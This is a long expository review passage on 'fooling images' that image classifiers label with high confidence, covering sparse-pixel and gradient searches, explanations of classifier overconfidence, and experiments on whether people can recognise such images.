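Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) made even sparser images before SPOOF. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, they thought the 2015 images still contained traces of their targets, and asked whether a picture without them could fool a network. Their "sparse fooling images" are a single flat colour with a few pixels changed.

They proved that such images exist for some simple models. The easiest case is a linear classifier with two classes and a black canvas. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two classes' weights for pixel $i$, $R$ the brightest value a pixel can take, and $I$ the set of changed pixels. Setting those pixels to full brightness gives a confidence of at least $M$ if

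$$R\sum_{i\in I}\delta_i\;\ge\;\ln\frac{M}{1-M}$$

The left side grows roughly in proportion to the number of changed pixels, if each helps about equally. The right side only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, when the confidence rises from 99% to 99.99%, so that rise takes about twice as many changed pixels.

They found the images with differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a population of candidates (here, sets of pixel positions and colours) and combines them to make new ones. It worked well on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The network VGG16 gave an all-black image 0% for "plane", and changing five pixels raised that to 99%. Five changed pixels on a black image gave an average of 99% in all ten classes.

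On ImageNet, five-pixel images almost always failed to fool ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues say the method failed there, but Kumano and colleagues did find one grey image with ten changed pixels that ResNet-50 scored as a centipede at 91%. As reasons for the failures, Kumano and colleagues noted that five pixels make up 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.01% of an ImageNet one, and that they had cut the search short because of the computation it required. Dog and cat classes were especially resistant, which they attributed to competition between similar breeds, one of two explanations that Nguyen and colleagues had offered.

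The number of pixels changed probably explains why SPOOF's results differed from those of differential evolution. SPOOF used fewer queries. Differential evolution with 500 candidates and 500 rounds needs about 250,000 for one ImageNet picture, five times SPOOF's budget, and the centipede took about 30 million. But SPOOF changed at least 600 pixels on ResNet-50, over a hundred times the five that differential evolution changed. It also chose them one by one and kept each gain, whereas differential evolution had to find a good combination of five at once. The CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation based on pixel count. For black images aimed at "car", a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 gave an average of 0% with five changed pixels, 33% with 25 and 99% with 125.

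For blue images aimed at "car", VGG16's confidence stayed at 0% even when differential evolution changed 125 pixels. Kumano and colleagues then tried a method that starts from a photograph of a car and uses gradients to look for a mostly blue image that produces similar activity in VGG16's second-to-last layer. This method succeeded, so the earlier 0% was the result of a poor search.

They blamed the networks' weakness on max pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and discards its exact position. In a test on handwritten digits, with black, grey and white backgrounds, a small convolutional network with max pooling gave at least 99% confidence in 28 of 30 combinations of digit and background. Without max pooling, the number fell to 13. A third design, CapsNet, never went above 21%, but its average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so its low scores are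 little evidence of resistance. Max pooling may make small networks easier to fool, but it cannot be necessary, because SPOOF fooled ViT-B/16, which has no max-pooling layers, in every class.

### Evidence from other groups

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of SPOOF, but independent work supports the broader finding that fooling images exist for classifiers after AlexNet. Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023), in *Fooling Examples*, used gradients against ResNet-50, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG16. They started from black, white or noisy canvases and changed every colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255. Between 94% and 99.5% of their images got the target label, depending on the network and the canvas. On ResNet-50 the rate was about 99% from three of the four canvases. Evolving static had given that network a median of only 79.51% on the larger budget, so the weak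 result was again due to the search method. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* adds a smaller piece of evidence, static-like images that ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, classified with confidence.

To make images that would also work on networks not used in the search, Zhang and colleagues randomly resized the image during the search, smoothed the gradient and carried over momentum from earlier steps. DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 66.5% of the black-canvas images made this way for ResNet-50, compared with 24.6% of those made by plain gradient ascent. Inception-v3 gave the target label to only 8.9% of the images made with the new method. Zhang and colleagues also made images for all four networks together and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, which recognised 63.4% of those that started from black and 0.2% of those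 that started from uniform noise.

Those are high success rates against a commercial system, but Google's service returns up to ten labels, and Zhang and colleagues counted a success if any of them was similar in meaning to the target. They also assumed, without testing it on people, that an image close to a blank canvas is unrecognisable. A change of 32 steps on a black canvas is enough to draw a dim but visible hammer, so some of the images that transferred best may have been faint pictures of their targets.

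In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) started from photographs that a network labelled correctly and changed them to be increasingly far from the originals, while keeping the network's confidence in the right label high. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, kept its label with nearly full confidence at every distance. VGG-16 gave the same label to 81% of the images at the smallest distance and to none at the largest. The evidence that people cannot recognise such images comes from a pilot with five participants, who saw CIFAR-10 pictures rather than ImageNet ones. Some of the object probably survives in the ImageNet images, because CLIP picked the right label out of ten for 33% of the most distorted ones.

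None of these experiments tested the most capable vision systems of 2026. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", but that description is generous, since the design dates from 2020. The networks they attacked are standard torchvision checkpoints with a fixed list of 1,000 labels, not the large multimodal models that answer questions about pictures. The same group has since used hill climbing on the image encoders OpenCLIP and DINOv3 instead of classifiers (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026, *SPOOK*). Applying SPOOF to a chatbot would not be straightforward, because the method needs an exact score after each of its 50,000 changes, and a reply in ordinary sentences does not provide one.

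## Why classifiers are confident about images unlike any they were trained on

Searches have found fooling images for every ImageNet classifier tested so far, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. It is partly that a classifier has to give every possible image a label. Each logit is also the sum of many thousands of small contributions, and a search can change an image so that they reinforce each other. A small part of a photograph is often enough for full confidence, so an image that contains something like that part and little else can fool the classifier. None of these mechanisms explains every kind of fooling image.

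### Class regions without an outer edge

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class, so nothing in its training keeps the "starfish" region close to the starfish photographs, which may fill only a tiny part of it. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images was that an image deep inside such a region could score highly even if it looked nothing like the photographs.

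A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, and an ordinary file allows 256 levels for each, so there are about $10^{362,507}$ possible images. A classifier trained on ImageNet divides them all among 1,000 classes, an average of about $10^{362,504}$ per class, but ImageNet supplies only roughly 1,300 photographs of each class.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, tested how far these regions extend. Their method starts from a photograph of one class, say a goose, and moves it towards a photograph of another, say a Scottish terrier, while keeping the confidence in "goose" high. At each step, let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the terrier and the current image, and $g$ the gradient of the classifier's loss for "goose", which rises as the confidence falls. The method removes the part of $\Delta x$ that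 lies along $g$:

$$\Delta x_\perp=\Delta x-\frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

It then moves the image a fraction of the way along the remainder, which is at right angles to the gradient. A short step in this direction therefore barely changes the confidence, and a small extra step against $g$ restores any that is lost. The gradient takes up only one of 150,528 independent directions, so the method has many others to move in.

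ResNet-50 still labelled the final image a goose with very high confidence, though a person would see a terrier. The method also worked for every pairing of five photographs from five classes. Confidence in "goose" stayed high for images along the straight line from the original goose image to the final one.

The final images are adversarial examples rather than fooling images, because people can still recognise the dog. They show that the region for "goose" is not a compact cluster around pictures of geese. When Balasubramanian and colleagues continued the line slightly past the final image, the confidence dropped quickly. An image far from the training photographs can therefore score highly while being very close to a boundary rather than "deep inside" a region.

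Open-ended regions explain why every image gets a label, but not why the confidence is high. A radial basis function (RBF) network makes the difference clear. Its logit for class $k$ is a sum over the training images $x_l$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

The weights $\alpha_{kl}$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the influence of each training image fades with distance. Far from all the training images, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$, or 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The network therefore has low confidence far from the data, even though it is discriminative and divides the whole space among its classes.

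Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network on random noise, and it never gave any digit more than 50% confidence. But its average confidence on ordinary handwritten digits was only 60.6%. The researchers also note that RBF networks generalise poorly because they respond only to inputs near particular points.

### Many small effects in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues trace the high scores to the way that a classifier adds up its inputs. In a linear classifier, the logit for a class is a weighted sum of the $n$ input values. If a search shifts each value by $\epsilon$, up where its weight $w_i$ is positive and down where it is negative, the logit rises by

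$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The individual shifts can be tiny because the total grows with the number of inputs.

In a made-up example, a classifier has 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and each input has a weight of size 0.01 in the target class's logit. If every input shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises this logit, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels, the logit rises by about 15. If all 1,000 logits started at zero and the other 999 stay there, the confidence in the target class goes from 0.1% to about 99.97%.

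Random noise has much less effect because its contributions to the logit mostly cancel. If every value varies at random over the whole range, its typical distance from mid-grey is 0.29, and the logit typically moves by $0.01\times0.29\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx1.1$. The aligned shift is 29 times smaller but moves the logit over 13 times as far. This would explain why large classifiers are unsure about random noise, while a search that starts from noise can still find a fooling image.

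The same sum covers sparse dots. Changing about 1,500 values by the full range raises the logit as much as changing all 150,528 by 0.01. The sparse images that Gupta and colleagues made with SPOOF have a similar number of changes. (The match in the number is partly luck, since I chose the weights for illustration, but the trade-off between number and size is general.)

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave linearly over long stretches. They checked this by moving an image of a handwritten 4 further and further in one direction and plotting the ten logits. The plots consisted of visibly straight pieces, and the scores became extreme once the image had stopped looking like a digit.

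On this account, shallow models should be confident about rubbish too. A softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, gave some digit a probability above 50% on 59.8% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 70.8% on those. The deep network passed 50% on nearly all of them, so depth worsened a problem that also occurs without it. But the noise was rather extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues drew each value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half the values were negative, which is impossible for a pixel on the usual scale. The typical noise image was also as far from black as an all-white picture is.

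Linearity may also explain why different networks often agree about a fooling image. If networks trained on the same data all approximate the same linear classifier, changing an image in one direction will raise the same logit in each. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and ran them through two shallow ones, a softmax regression and an RBF network. When both the deep network and the softmax regression were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Shared linearity cannot be the full explanation on ImageNet, where AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on only about a fifth of the 2015 images.

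*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raises the objection that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples at all. Its evidence is a pair of artificial classes of 100-by-100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Applying the usual method for making an adversarial example to an image of one class turns it into a genuine image of the other. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s, however, a person cannot readily make out either digit in the weights, and shifting images by 0.25 along them raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

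The objection is about adversarial examples, but it also applies to fooling images. Small effects easily add up to a high score, though whether the resulting image looks like anything depends on the pattern of the weights, which the linearity argument does not predict.

Real classifiers also depart from linearity in a way that makes them harder to fool. In a linear softmax classifier, the logarithm of the confidence is a concave function of the image, so it has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. SPOOF could fail on such a classifier only by running out of tries. It failed for some classes on AlexNet, and unless those classes just needed more tries, AlexNet's logits must be far from linear between a black canvas and a fooling image.

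### Confidence along a ray

Many networks become exactly linear if one goes far enough from the data. They are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network as confident as one likes. The proof runs as follows:

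1. Fix which ReLUs are on and which are off. Every layer is then a weighted sum plus a constant, so the whole network is affine, with logits $f(x)=Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.
2. Take an input $x$ and follow the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows from zero. There are only finitely many on-off patterns and so finitely many regions. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because a convex region would contain the stretch in between. After a finite number of crossings, it therefore stays in one region for good.
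3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit has the steepest slope, $\langle v_{k^*},x\rangle$. Its confidence is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{\alpha\langle v_l-v_{k^*},\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $\langle v_l-v_{k^*},x\rangle$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence tends to one.

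For example, suppose one class has a slope 0.5 higher than the other 999 and the constants are equal. Scaling the input by 23 gives a lead of 11.5 and 99% confidence, and scaling it by 33 gives 99.99%.

The theorem has several conditions. Every part of the network must be piecewise affine, which covers convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling. No two rows of $V$ may be identical in any region, because two classes with the same slope could continue to split the confidence however large the input became. Hein and colleagues consider such duplicates hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The phrase "almost any input" excludes inputs for which classes tie exactly for the steepest slope. The input must also be free to grow without limit.

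Images break that last condition. A pixel value has a maximum, so the ray leaves the permitted range as soon as its brightest value gets there. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. (The original AlexNet does not quite satisfy the first condition either, since it includes a normalisation step that is not piecewise affine.)

Their experiments partly fill the gap. They multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that brought a network's confidence to 99.9%, then made the result a valid image again by clipping it, which changes any value above 1 to 1. They used four datasets of small pictures, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

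| Training data | Median factor needed for 99.9% | Share of clipped images above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Noise multiplied by 8.1 has about 88% of its values above 1, so the clipped CIFAR-10 images must have been mostly white with scattered darker or coloured specks. These are valid images with high scores, and finding them required searching over only one number, the multiplier. However, the method offers no way to choose the class.

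Hein and colleagues also started from smoothed noise and used a gradient search to change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The search raised average confidence in the top class from between 46% and 83%, depending on the dataset, to 100% on all four datasets.

Clipping moves an image off its ray, so the theorem does not imply the scores in the table. The experiments show separately that these networks are confident about many images within the permitted range. The experiments used only pictures at most 32 pixels wide and datasets with at most 100 classes. The theorem shows that ordinary training cannot make a ReLU network unsure everywhere far from its data, but it does little to explain why AlexNet labelled a particular piece of static a lion.

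### Transformers and layer normalisation

The theorem does not apply to ViT-B/16, because transformers use layer normalisation. This step takes a list of activations $h$, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If every activation becomes ten times larger, so do $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the result stays the same. The logits therefore level off as an input is scaled up.

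Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks that learn to predict a number. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input, however far from the training data. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In small ordinary networks fitted to a sine wave, a line and a parabola, they found that predictions beyond the training data continued in a straight line without normalisation and soon flattened out with it.

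Even so, the transformer ViT-B/16 was the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' three networks to fool with static or dots. This is compatible with the proof, because a bounded logit can still be large enough to produce high confidence. Suppose that the last layer receives 768 normalised values of size 1 and that, for each value, the difference between the target's weight and every other class's weight favours the target by 0.015. The target's logit then leads every other by $768\times0.015\approx11.5$, which gives the target 99% confidence in a classifier with 1,000 classes. The proof also concerns averages over random starting weights in regression, not softmax confidence. Layer normalisation removes one cause of overconfidence, but that cause has a limited effect on ordinary images anyway.

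*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) instead attributes this confidence to the training data, arguing that models trained on carefully selected, unambiguous pictures tend to become highly confident about all inputs. The usual training loss is consistent with this. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the loss is $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, which is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and reaches zero only at 100%. Training therefore keeps pushing the correct label's score further above the others, and no training image has a target that spreads probability evenly across the labels.

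This goes too far as a general rule, since AlexNet was often unsure even about ordinary photographs. It more convincingly explains why nothing in training lowers confidence on strange images. The same paper tested vision-language models, which answer in text, on photographs with added noise. When the prompt allowed them to reject an image, they rejected more images as the noise increased. However, the test used degraded photographs, without searching for versions that would score highly.

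### A small part of the evidence is enough

None of this explains why the 2015 pattern for "remote control" had buttons and the one for "baseball" had red stitching. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the geometric structure of those images to the search procedure, and CPPNs do draw regular patterns whatever the target. But the stitching has to come from the classifier, because the search procedure has no information of its own about what a baseball looks like.

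Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that cannot use the overall shape of an object. Their BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 in which each of the final features depends only on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every square for every class and averages the scores. If $e_c(p)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in square $p$, and there are $P$ squares, the logit is

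$$\ell_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}e_c(p)$$

BagNet's average ignores where the squares are, but with 33-pixel squares its top five labels still included the correct class for 87.6% of test photographs. With 17-pixel squares they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. A classifier can evidently do well on ImageNet without information about how the parts of an object fit together.

BagNets use some evidence that isn't part of the object. They often identify a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up for the camera. They identify book jackets mainly by the text, and confuse them with websites and printed T-shirts.

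Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, five unconnected wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. The repeated patterns in the 2015 images fit this well. In a made-up example, a square with buttons scores 20 for "remote control", a blank square scores 0, and all other classes score 0 everywhere. If buttons fill a quarter of the picture, the logit is 5 and the confidence is 13%. If they fill all of it, the logit is 20 and the confidence is 99.9998%. Removing a quarter of the buttons from the full picture lowers the logit to 15, but the confidence is still 99.97%. Nguyen and colleagues saw similarly small drops when they removed copies of a motif.

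Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge used an algorithm to scramble photographs into textures, keeping their local features but losing their overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, although people find them much harder to identify. In another test, they covered several parts of an image at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of covering each part alone. For VGG-16, the two nearly matched when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart.

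Deeper networks rely less exclusively on local features. When Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important, about 13% of the picture, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 15%, while ResNet-152's fell only to 37%. If deeper networks depend more on how distant parts of an image fit together, repeated motifs should fool them less effectively. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that CPPN patterns scored much lower on ResNet-50 than on AlexNet, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

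Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied classifiers by removing pixels from photographs. They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least, until only the most useful pixels remained. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough for 99% confidence.

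A ResNet18 trained on whole pictures correctly classified 95.2% of the whole test pictures and 94.8% of the 5% remnants, and it was slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the remnants averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of the remnants therefore differ from fooling images only in that every visible pixel comes from a real photograph of the target.

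On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used gradients to remove many pixels at a time. Inception-v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the edges and away from the object. In one image of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that such pixels carry real statistical signals in the datasets. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on the 5% remnants reached nearly full accuracy on the remnants of test pictures. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the first network chose which pixels to keep in order to preserve its own label, so the positions of those pixels may reveal the label. When the experiment kept a random 5% instead, the new networks reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. That is still about five times the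 rate of guessing, so some real signal survives in a random 5% of pixels, but the selection may account for part of the gap between the two results.

The remnants also depended heavily on the network that selected them. That network, a ResNet18, classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached just 25.8%.

### Static, regular patterns and a few dots

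Linearity explains static better than it explains other kinds of fooling image. A search that can set each of an image's 150,528 values separately can make all their small effects raise the score, and the resulting image will look like noise if the weights do. Local features add little to this explanation, since nobody has found recognisable fragments in the static.

Regular patterns need a different explanation, because a CPPN cannot set pixels one by one and so cannot make thousands of independent changes that all raise the score. It can repeat a motif, and if a network adds up local evidence, each copy raises the score. This explains the buttons and stitching, and why people often see how an image relates to its label once they know the label.

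Dots fall between the two. SPOOF makes a thousand or more changes, enough for small effects to add up, and Carter and colleagues' remnants confirm that a classifier doesn't need most of a picture. With weights of 0.01, five pixels with three colour values each can add at most 0.15 to a logit, so five dots should be too few on ImageNet, and they almost always were.

Neither the linear sum nor the local features of real centipedes obviously explains why ResNet-50 scored Kumano and colleagues' grey image with ten changed pixels as a centipede at 91%. If the logits started equal, the centipede logit needed a lead of about 9.2 from only 30 colour values. That averages about 0.3 per value, which is not a small effect. Something in ResNet-50 responded very strongly to that particular arrangement of pixels.

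None of these mechanisms predicts which network will be easiest to fool. All the networks have open-ended regions, and the ReLU theorem covers ResNet-50 but not ViT-B/16, even though ResNet-50 was harder to fool with static. If linearity is the main cause, ViT-B/16's logits should have larger gradients with respect to the pixels than ResNet-50's, or gradients that keep their direction for longer during a search. Researchers could measure both, but Gupta and colleagues recorded scores and numbers of changed pixels, not gradients.

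## What people see in fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" in the abstract of their 2015 paper, but they relied on their own judgement and did not test the claim on other viewers. Psychologists have since run such tests and disagree about the results, partly because recognising an image can mean three different things. A person might name the target without help, choose its label from a list, or see the likeness only after hearing the label. Nearly all the experiments asked people to choose a label, although the definition of a fooling image depends on whether people can name the target without help.

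### Guessing the network's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported eight online experiments, each with a new group of 200 people (400 in one). Five used the 2015 fooling images. In most of these five, participants were told that a machine had labelled each picture and that its labels were sometimes surprising, and they had to guess the label. The pictures were 48 CPPN patterns and eight squares of evolved static.

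| Task | Images | People counted | Chance | Average agreement with the network | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 48 patterns | 185 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Network's first choice or its second | 48 patterns | 181 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 48 patterns | 161 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
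| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 48 patterns | 174 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Find the image that fits a label | 8 static | 167 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |

The counts leave out people who quit early or typically answered in under a second. Most of the averages come from a later reanalysis, because Zhou and Firestone gave an average only for the first task and otherwise reported the last two columns.

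In the first task, the wrong label came from one of the other 47 images, which could make the choice easy. For example, AlexNet had labelled a round golden blob "bagel", and someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" could get it right from the colour alone. The second task was harder because the wrong label was AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still favoured AlexNet's first choice, though less often.

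When people could see all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. Asking "What is this?" instead of "What did the machine say?" made almost no difference, so the agreement did not depend on people trying to think like a machine, although they could still see the 48 labels.

For the evolved static, participants saw all eight images at once, together with a label and five photographs of the thing it named, and picked the image that best fitted the label. The photographs probably helped. Zhou and Firestone also mention that a small "object", often near the centre, is visible in each image on very close inspection.

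Accuracy on the static-like images rose over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that people can learn to read such images. Accuracy could also have risen through elimination. With eight labels and eight images, a person who has already matched one image to "robin" has fewer images left to consider for "centipede".

The other three experiments used adversarial examples, where people had to guess the network's mistake about a picture they could recognise. Average agreement was 73.5% for photographs with a patch of noise in one corner and 59.6% for altered 3D objects, both against 50% by chance. For altered digits it was only 16%, against 11.1% by chance. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtler changes may affect people too, but their work concerns recognisable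 photographs.

### How much agreement there was

Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol replied in 2020 with *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They accepted that people agreed with the network more often than chance, but objected to figures such as "88% of people".

With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random should match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with AlexNet, and half of those with exactly one. If $k$ is the number of matches, random guessing gives

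$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^k\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This puts 37.2% of guessers at exactly one match and 26.4% at two or more. Adding half of the first figure to the second gives 45%, the share of people guessing at random who would count as agreeing with the network. The 88% is well above that, but it doesn't show how many images each person labelled differently from the network. On average, people matched AlexNet on about five of the 48, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half.

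The agreement was also uneven across images. People did very well on the chain-link fence, which simply looks like a chain-link fence, and fairly well on patterns with a suggestive feature, such as the repeated rectangles of the "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 images they did no better than chance. (Zhou and Firestone's 79% implies only ten such images. They counted any image that was numerically above chance, while Dujmović and colleagues presumably required a statistically reliable difference.)

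For three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not AlexNet's. Out of 48 labels, AlexNet's ranked ninth on average, or tenth when the question was "What is this?". This is poor evidence that people can decipher the images, but a label with no visible connection to its image would rank about 24th. Most of the images evidently share something with their labels, even if they share it with several other labels too.

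### Changing the labels and the images

If people were using rough cues such as colour and curvature, labels that fit the same cues should confuse them. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 patterns and four labels for each. One pattern, which AlexNet labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. Half of the 200 participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for this pattern, and between similarly close labels for the others. The other half saw AlexNet's label with three random ones. On average, participants agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with close ones, where chance was 25%. AlexNet had chosen its label from 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

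This shows that Zhou and Firestone's runner-up test was less demanding than it sounds. When a network is over 99% sure of one label, it gives almost no weight to its second choice, which need not be the alternative a person would find most tempting. The new test was deliberately demanding, because the researchers picked alternatives that seemed to fit the image. It measures whether AlexNet's label describes the picture better than the best rivals a person can think of, so a label with a real but loose resemblance to the picture would fail.

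The choice of image mattered at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues' five runs had produced five patterns for every class. Dujmović's group asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the target, then showed the best matches to one new group and the worst to another. Both groups chose between AlexNet's label and randomly drawn alternatives. People who saw the best matches agreed with AlexNet far more often than chance, while those who saw the worst agreed less often than chance. Some difference was inevitable because the images had been selected this way. The more informative result is that AlexNet was just as confident about the worst matches as about the best.

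A further experiment compared patterns with static, and ImageNet images with digit images. With ten labels to choose from, agreement averaged 26% on the ImageNet images and was close to the 10% chance level on the digits. It was exactly at chance for digit static and only slightly higher for digit patterns, so the vertical bars that Nguyen and colleagues had noticed in many images for "1" were of little help to people who didn't know what to look for.

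People could not match static made by following the gradient to its label either. The Bristol group made images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified with over 99% confidence, showed people three at a time, and asked which one fitted a label and its five example photographs. People's choices agreed with the network's at chance overall, and no single image did reliably better. The task closely resembled Zhou and Firestone's, with fewer images to choose from, so the difference in results probably comes from how the static was made.

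Dujmović's group also tested whether people agree more with networks when the networks agree with each other, and found that such agreement did not make evolved patterns any clearer to people. From 10,000 patterns, they discarded any that simply depicted their class and selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of about 93%. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were close.

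### Naming, choosing and seeing a likeness

Neither paper measured how often people name the target without help. Zhou and Firestone doubted that their participants could easily have identified the targets with no idea of the options. The closest to a naming test was a preliminary step in the Bristol group's last experiment, in which 20 people each wrote three labels of their own for every image. The researchers used these labels only to pick tempting alternatives to the target. Nguyen and colleagues' claim about unprompted viewers is therefore still mostly an informed guess, plausible for most of the patterns but clearly wrong for the chain-link fence.

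Both groups measured how people choose labels from a list, and their results are compatible. People can rule out most labels by colour or shape when the labels are unrelated, but not when they are close alternatives. Neither kind of list is the correct one. Sorting pictures into "bagel" and "pinwheel" is easier than the task AlexNet had, but an image of an orange curve may not contain enough information for a person to choose between "volcano" and "lighter".

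People see the likeness even more easily once they are told the label, and this is the strongest argument against calling the images "unrecognisable". Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking as if it *is* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, but a classifier has no output for that distinction and has to pick the best label it has. This explains why it picks a particular label better than it explains why it gives that label a score of 99%.

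They suggest that people's answers could look equally confident if treated as votes and put through softmax. Whether they do depends on the scale of the numbers used. Suppose that 30% of 167 people pick one of eight labels and 10% pick each of the others. Applying softmax to the proportions, 0.3 and 0.1, gives the favourite about 15%. Applying it to the vote counts, roughly 50 and 17, gives practically 100%. A high softmax score can therefore come from a modest preference and is not evidence that anyone felt certain.

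Researchers still disagree about what the shared features show about vision. Zhou and Firestone take them as a sign that people and networks respond to some of the same things. Dujmović and colleagues reply that such features only narrow the options for people, but are enough for the network to decide on a label. They also doubt that poor eyesight explains the failures, because the same algorithm made some patterns that people could match to their labels and others that they could not.

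### Noise that matches a photograph inside the network

A fooling image made by raising a class score might excite a network in a way that no photograph does. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, set a stricter target. They took a photograph and recorded the activity $A$ that it produced at one stage of a network. Then they started from noise and followed the gradient for 24,000 steps to make the new image's activity $A'$ as similar as possible, by reducing

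$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

Feather and colleagues use the term "model metamer" for an image made to produce nearly the same activity as a photograph at one stage of a network. The name comes from metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that people see as the same colour. Each later stage works only from the output of earlier ones, so an image that matches at one stage also matches at every later stage, including the final label. They kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's more closely than the activity matched in any of a million random pairs of images, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

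The metamers came from 400 photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as bears, bicycles and clocks. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each experiment had about 20 online participants, all of whom had passed a screening test. They recognised ordinary photographs at least as well as people in a similar laboratory test, who got about 89% right.

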